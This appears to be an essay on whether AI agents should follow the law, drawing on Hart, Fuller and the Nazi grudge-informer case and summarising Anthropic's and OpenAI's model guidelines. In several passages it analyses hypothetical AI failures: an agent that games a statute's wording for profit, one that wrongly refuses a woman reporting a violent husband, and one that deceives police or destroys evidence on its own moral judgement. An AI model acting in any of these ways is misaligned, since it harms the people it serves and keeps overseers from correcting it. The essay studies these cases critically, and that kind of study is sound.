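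Hernandez Delgado expects this from systems that developers train to satisfy the wording of legal rules. An advanced agent may look for the nearest plan that the wording does not block. She argues that if developers try to fix this by having the agent follow the law's purpose as well, it must work out what the rule is for, which takes moral or social reasoning and "collapses back into value alignment". Developers who chose law to avoid disputes about values would face those disputes again.

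People disagree about the purpose of insider-trading law. On one view, it is meant to keep markets fair for people without inside information. On another, it is meant to stop people from misusing information that belongs to someone else. Suppose the two companies learn of the tip and permit the agent to trade on it. If the law protects the companies' information, their permission might remove the objection, but if it protects other investors, the trade is still wrong. An agent that follows the law's purpose has to choose between these views or find an authority that has already chosen.

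Often there is such an authority. Courts may have settled what the statute protects, or the legislature may have explained it in a preamble. An agent can ask what the legislators were trying to protect without asking what it would protect in their place, just as a judge can apply a tax relief she considers foolish. So following the law's purpose needn't mean acting on the developer's values or the agent's own. Hernandez Delgado's objection is more persuasive where these sources conflict or leave the purpose unclear. Even where the purpose is clear, somebody has to decide whether the agent should put text or purpose first. Kolt and colleagues list this among the design decisions that legal alignment requires, and a developer who makes it takes a position on a question that divides judges.

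Researchers could include the supplier's shares in their tests. An agent that refuses the forbidden trade but buys the supplier's shares is following the letter of the law. An agent that refuses both while the merger is secret, but will buy the supplier's shares once the merger is public, is probably following the law's purpose. It would then have some grasp of what the rule protects, which an agent that merely obeys may lack. It might still not care about what the rule protects, since an AI henchman would need much the same understanding to find a profitable gap in the statute.

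## The wartime informer: obeying wicked law

In October 1944 a German soldier spent one day at home between postings. He told his wife what he thought of Hitler and the other Nazi leaders, and said it was a pity that the July plot to kill Hitler had failed. She had turned to other men during his absence and wanted to be rid of him. She reported his remarks to the local party leader, adding that a man who said such things did not deserve to live, and then testified against him on oath. A military court sentenced him to death. The authorities held him for a little over a week, then sent him back to the front instead of executing him.

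After the war, prosecutors charged the wife with unlawfully depriving her husband of his liberty, a crime under the German Criminal Code of 1871, which had stayed in force throughout the Nazi period. She replied that he had broken the law and that a court had convicted him for it. Hart and Fuller argued about her case in 1958.

The rule about school buses protects children, and the Eighth Amendment protects prisoners. An AI agent that reliably follows such laws, in letter and purpose, does a lot of good, but it does harm if it follows a wicked law just as reliably.

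### What the court decided

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, reported that the court of appeal convicted the wife by refusing to treat the Nazi statute as law, because the statute was "contrary to the sound conscience and sense of justice of all decent ...". This version is wrong, though it is the one most people who know the case have heard. Yasaki (1962), in *On the discussion of fidelity to and validity of Nazi Laws*, traces the mistake mainly to a report in the Harvard Law Review, which the legal scholar H. O. Pappe corrected in 1960.

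On 27 July 1949, the court of appeal in Bamberg called the 1934 and 1938 statutes highly iniquitous and said that most Germans had experienced them as instruments of terror. But it did not hold that they violated natural law, the higher moral law that some philosophers think can invalidate a statute, because they had only ordered people to keep quiet, not to do something that all civilised nations would condemn. In the court's view, the wife had offended the conscience of decent people by choosing to use the statutes.

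Hart later acknowledged the correction in a footnote and said readers could treat his version as hypothetical. That is reasonable for his philosophical question of what to do about a wicked but valid statute. But the court's actual reasoning is more useful for thinking about AI agents, because it distinguishes people who use a law from people who apply it.

### Using a law and applying it

According to the Bamberg court, the judges who sentenced the husband had a duty to apply the statutes, so they had not acted illegally. The wife had a right to report him but no duty to. She knew her report would bring him at least a year in prison and possibly death. In the court's view, she had committed the crime through the judges, as a poisoner might use an unsuspecting postman.

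David Dyzenhaus (2008), in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*, finds this reasoning contrived. He points out that if the statutes had required citizens to report such remarks, the wife could have given the same excuse as the judges, unless the law was so unjust that the court would have considered it void. Her guilt therefore depended on the Nazi statutes having no such requirement.

In 1952 the Federal Supreme Court reasoned differently in a very similar case, holding that the wartime judges had themselves broken the law. The statute covered public remarks, and a husband talking to his wife would not normally expect her to repeat what he said. The death sentence was also grossly disproportionate, and the judges had imposed it under government pressure to suppress criticism. The informer was therefore an accessory to their crime. She could not plead that she had trusted the court, because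 ordinary Germans knew what such courts were like. The Supreme Court set aside her acquittal and sent the case back.

Few judges were punished for decisions like these. In *Judging as Crime*, Stute (2022) describes how unwilling German judges were after the war to hold other judges criminally responsible, even for what those judges had done under the Nazis. German judges were less lenient towards East German judges after reunification.

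Suppose the wife had asked an AI assistant in 1944 to help her write the denunciation. A law-following assistant would have checked whether the letter was legal. No court of the time would have convicted her, so if the assistant checked by predicting a court's ruling, it would have found no objection, even though the same letter was treated as a crime five years later.

Suppose an AI system had replaced the military judges. If it had read the statute as the Federal Supreme Court later did and ignored government pressure, it would have acquitted the husband. So obedience to law might have saved him if an AI system had been his judge, but it would not have stopped one from helping his wife.

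### Hart: law, but too evil to obey

Hart was answering the German jurist Gustav Radbruch, who had been a positivist before the Nazis came to power. Radbruch came to believe that positivism had left German lawyers helpless, because it taught them that a statute was law however wicked. After the war he argued that an extremely unjust statute is not law.

Hart thought the lawyers had made a different mistake, which was to assume that a valid rule must be obeyed. He preferred to say that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed", a moral criticism anyone can understand. Denying that a published statute is really law, when judges enforce it every day, invites a philosophical argument, but people need a reason to resist.

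For the same reason, he wanted the post-war authorities to be candid about the wife. They could let her go or punish her under a new, openly retroactive statute. Either choice would be bad. The second would sacrifice the principle that people should be able to know in advance what is criminal, but at least everyone would see the sacrifice.

On Hart's view, an agent that merely obeys asks whether a statute is valid but fails to ask whether anyone ought to follow it. Understanding the law better wouldn't fix this. Hart describes judges under a tyranny who choose sentences that will terrify the public while keeping a prisoner's family between fear and hope. Their decisions are intelligent and serve the regime's purposes well. An AI judge that was good at working out what its rulers wanted a law to achieve could be worse than one that applied the words mechanically.

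Hart's advice is easier for a citizen to follow than for a judge. Dyzenhaus argues that on Hart's own theory a legal system depends on judges who apply its valid rules, so a judge who refuses to apply one because it is immoral has stopped acting as a judge. A human judge can at least resign, and an AI judge could similarly decline the case and give its reason, which would be more candid than inventing a reading of the statute that lets the defendant go. But the government loses an experienced judge when a human resigns, whereas it might replace the AI system the same day.

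### Fuller: a regime with little law left

Fuller charged Hart with ignoring the internal "morality of order" without which no law can exist. He thought the Nazis had damaged legality so badly that it was misleading to describe the problem as a conflict between valid law and morality. In July 1934, for example, the government passed a statute to legalise killings that Hitler had already ordered. In a passage Yasaki quotes, Fuller suggests that where people are tempted to call a statute too evil to be law, they could usually say instead that it came from a system "so oblivious to the morality of law" that it does not deserve to be called law.

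The husband's trial supports Fuller. He noticed in 1958, before Pappe published his corrections, that the statute was aimed at public remarks and that the courts had stretched it to cover private ones, which is a failure of congruence. Pappe added that a dictator mainly wants to be able to decide arbitrarily. Such a ruler is unlikely to announce this in a statute, and will prefer to pressure judges who are still supposed to be applying the old criminal code.

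Despite their dispute, Hart and Fuller both preferred a retroactive statute for dealing with the informers. Fuller preferred it because it would keep this clean-up separate from the ordinary work of the courts. But he had more sympathy than Hart for the judges who could not wait for a statute. They had to restore respect for law and justice at the same time, and he feared that people would take revenge themselves if the courts waited.

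If Fuller is right, a law-following agent under such a regime should look beyond the text of the statute and check whether the government publishes its rules, whether the courts apply them as written, and whether officials are deciding cases by telephone. If the legal system fails these checks badly enough, much of what is in the statute book is not law the agent has to follow. This test is attractive to developers because an agent could apply much of it without judging whether the content of any law is just.

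It would not catch every wicked law, however. Fuller believed that coherence and goodness have more affinity than coherence and evil, so a government that has to state and justify its rules will tend to make better ones. He admitted this might seem naive. But American fugitive slave laws were published, and courts enforced them openly for decades. Huckleberry Finn broke those laws when he helped Jim, and an agent that followed them would have sent Jim back.

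### Green: the wrongs that law makes possible

Green (2008) argues in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* that Fuller saw only half of the connection between law and morality. Law has its own virtues, but it also makes certain wrongs possible, even when it is working as it should.

Green builds on Hart's remark about societies that live by custom alone. A customary rule exists only if most people accept it, so it is hard to use one against a large part of the population. A legal system needs that acceptance only from its officials. A society that moves from custom to law gains efficiency and the ability to change its rules deliberately, but its rulers can oppress people whose support they don't need. The rules may also become so technical that ordinary people no longer recognise them as their own. Some people who ought to resist an injustice may keep quiet because legal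 order serves them well.

Green says the characteristic vice of legal systems is legalism, which means valuing legality at the expense of other virtues and letting law drift away from the life it is supposed to regulate. He compares it to tyranny, which Aristotle regarded as the corrupt form of kingship. The rule of law can't cure legalism, since it works by subjecting lawmakers and officials to more law.

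Fuller therefore suspects that a cruel legal system has too little legality, while Green, following Hart, allows that it may have plenty, because officials can apply hideously oppressive laws with "the most pedantic impartiality".

An agent that merely obeys the law comes close to embodying legalism, since legality is its only virtue. Such agents would also increase the risk that Green describes. They would refuse to help a would-be dictator who broke the law, but a government that oppressed a minority lawfully could use them to replace reluctant clerks and police officers.

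### A well-made law against private speech

To see the effects of obedience when legality is intact, suppose a government repairs every legal fault in the 1944 case. It announces that from 1 January anyone who insults the head of state, even at home, will go to prison for a year, and that every household AI assistant must report such insults within a day. The law is general, public, prospective and clear. People can easily obey it, and the courts apply it exactly as written.

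A man at his kitchen table would like to tell his wife what he thinks of the head of state. Suppose that speaking freely is worth 20 to him and a year in prison would cost him 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) If *q* is the chance that someone reports him, the average value of speaking is:

20 − 10,000*q*

Without the assistant, the only possible informer is his wife. If he thinks the chance she would report him is one in 1,000, speaking is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so he speaks. With an assistant that always obeys the law, speaking is worth 20 − 10,000 = −9,980, so he says nothing. He would stay silent even if the assistant ignored the law nine times out of ten. He would speak only if the total chance of a report were below one in 500.

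The pedestrian waiting for a driverless taxi gained from the taxi's reliability because the law required the taxi to protect her. The man at the table can predict his assistant just as well, which lets him stay out of prison by keeping quiet, but his silence is what the government wanted. An assistant that disobeyed the law would be less predictable but much better for him.

This case is awkward for two of the arguments for extending the value of legality to subjects. If compliance shares in the good that law does, as the argument from contribution holds, the assistant's report must also share in the harm. The case is also awkward for the argument from reciprocity. This government makes and applies its rules well, yet it is very hard to believe that anyone owes it a report on a conversation at home. A defender could say that people owe fidelity only when the laws are also reasonably just,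 but then good lawmaking is no longer enough to create the obligation.

The argument from agency is less vulnerable, because a person who understands the reporting law and decides to comply is using the abilities that legality respects, though she is using them badly. The wife in 1944 also understood the law and how to use it.

### Fewer laws, or the freedom to refuse

One reply is to require an AI agent to follow only the core laws that O'Keefe and colleagues care most about, so it wouldn't have to enforce every petty regulation. But that core includes criminal law, and the statutes in the informer case were criminal. Constitutional law is a better safeguard where courts enforce it, because an agent could then treat a statute against private speech as invalid. But although Germany's 1919 constitution protected free expression, an emergency decree suspended that protection in February 1933,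 within weeks of Hitler taking office.

A second reply is to let the agent refuse to do things that are lawful but gravely wrong. The Bamberg court distinguished laws that order people to keep silent from laws that order them to act. Most criminal laws are of the first kind, in that they tell people what not to do, so an agent that declines a task rarely breaks one. The assistant in 1944 could have refused to help with the denunciation without violating any statute, since the wife had no duty to report her husband.

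The third reply adds a limit to the second. The agent may refuse, but it may not break the law on the basis of its own moral judgement. It could decline to write the letter, but it could not forge a pass to get the husband out of prison.

These two policies are compatible until the law commands the agent to act. The household assistant breaks the reporting law by staying silent, so it has to give up one of the two policies. Its developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand not to sell assistants in that country, or to sell only those that cannot listen. That would leave the decision with people who can be held responsible for it, but only if the developer is willing to lose the business.

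On Radbruch's view, an extremely unjust statute is not law, so an agent that ignores it is still following the law. But the agent has to make a moral judgement to decide that the statute is extremely unjust, and calling its refusal obedience hides that judgement. Hart's preference for candour also applies here, because people can check the agent's judgement if it says that it refuses on moral grounds instead of misdescribing the law.

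### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among many considerations for Claude to weigh when deciding whether to help, rather than making legality the test of what Claude may do. Anthropic also wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop if the law permits something terrible or itself deteriorates. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

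Anthropic limits the form this refusal can take. Claude may object openly and decline to take part, but it should not deceive the people it works for, sabotage the task or resist being shut down. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could do serious damage. If Claude's moral reasoning leads it into serious conflict with basic norms that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

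OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revises often. In the late 2025 editions, OpenAI gave its models a plainer rule about law, which was to comply with applicable laws and not engage in illegal activity. It also told them not to enforce law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. OpenAI itself committed never to let people use its models for certain grave harms, including persecution and mass surveillance. That commitment applies even where local law allows the harm. Under a statute like the reporting law, it would conflict with the rule to comply with applicable laws.

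Both companies therefore combine refusal with restraint, though Anthropic relies more on the model's conscience and OpenAI more on stated limits. Under either document, an assistant that overheard the husband should not have informed on him of its own accord, even if it did not recognise that the statute was wicked, because both companies discourage their models from informing on anyone. If the wife had asked an assistant for help with her letter, its decision would have been harder, because it would have had to recognise what was wrong with a lawful request.

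### When the AI's moral judgement is mistaken

If an AI agent's moral judgement fails, it may see nothing wrong with the wife's letter, or it may learn the wrong lesson from her case and object when another woman asks for help reporting a husband who has threatened to kill her.

| Policy | It sees nothing wrong with the denunciation | It wrongly objects to reporting the violent husband |
|---|---|---|
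| Carry out every lawful order | Writes the letter, as it would have done anyway | Writes the report despite its objection |
| Carry out every order that core law allows | Writes the letter | Writes the report despite its objection |
| Refuse grave wrongs, but never break the law | Writes the letter | Refuses, and the woman has to find help elsewhere |
| Break the law when conscience requires it | Writes the letter | May warn the husband or destroy evidence |

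The agent's moral mistakes don't affect the first two policies, because neither uses its moral judgement, but both leave people exposed to the lawgiver's mistakes. Restricting the agent to core law has a further drawback, because somebody has to decide which laws are core, and a routine licensing rule left off the list may be all that protects a tenant from a faulty boiler.

Under the third policy, people can usually recover from a mistaken refusal. The woman can write the report herself or ring the police. But this depends on her having another way to get help. If the same model also answers the police station's phone and sorts its reports, it could make the same mistake everywhere she seeks help, and it would make it with thousands of other women too. An agent that is free to refuse should therefore say plainly that it is refusing, and in public services it should pass the case to a person.

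The fourth policy has the worst failures. An agent willing to deceive the police for a good cause will also deceive them for a bad one it has mistaken for good, and the deception makes the mistake harder to discover. Someone who trusted the agent's moral judgement completely might accept this, but nobody currently has good grounds for that much trust.

Anthropic's advice to distrust conclusions that conflict with widely shared norms should prevent some of these mistakes, but it is least reliable when most people in the society around an agent have come to accept something terrible. The Bamberg court also appealed to common decency, and assumed that most Germans had kept it throughout the Nazi years. Yasaki objects that this was largely a presumption. He adds that people had appealed to what the population accepted to justify Nazi laws as well as to condemn them.

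Forbidding an agent to break the law also does harm when the agent's judgement is right. Suppose a family is hiding in an attic, the police ask the building's AI caretaker whether anyone is upstairs, and the law requires an answer. A human caretaker who lied would deserve great credit. The AI caretaker is not allowed to lie, and staying silent would also break the law and give the police a reason to search.

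This drawback is probably acceptable in a country whose laws are mostly decent, where courts correct many of the bad ones and people can still disobey for themselves. It would have been far too serious in Germany in 1944. Developers can't be sure that a country will stay decent for as long as their agents are in use there, so it also matters which jobs people give those agents. The family in the attic would be safer with a human caretaker, or with no caretaker, than with an AI agent in that job.
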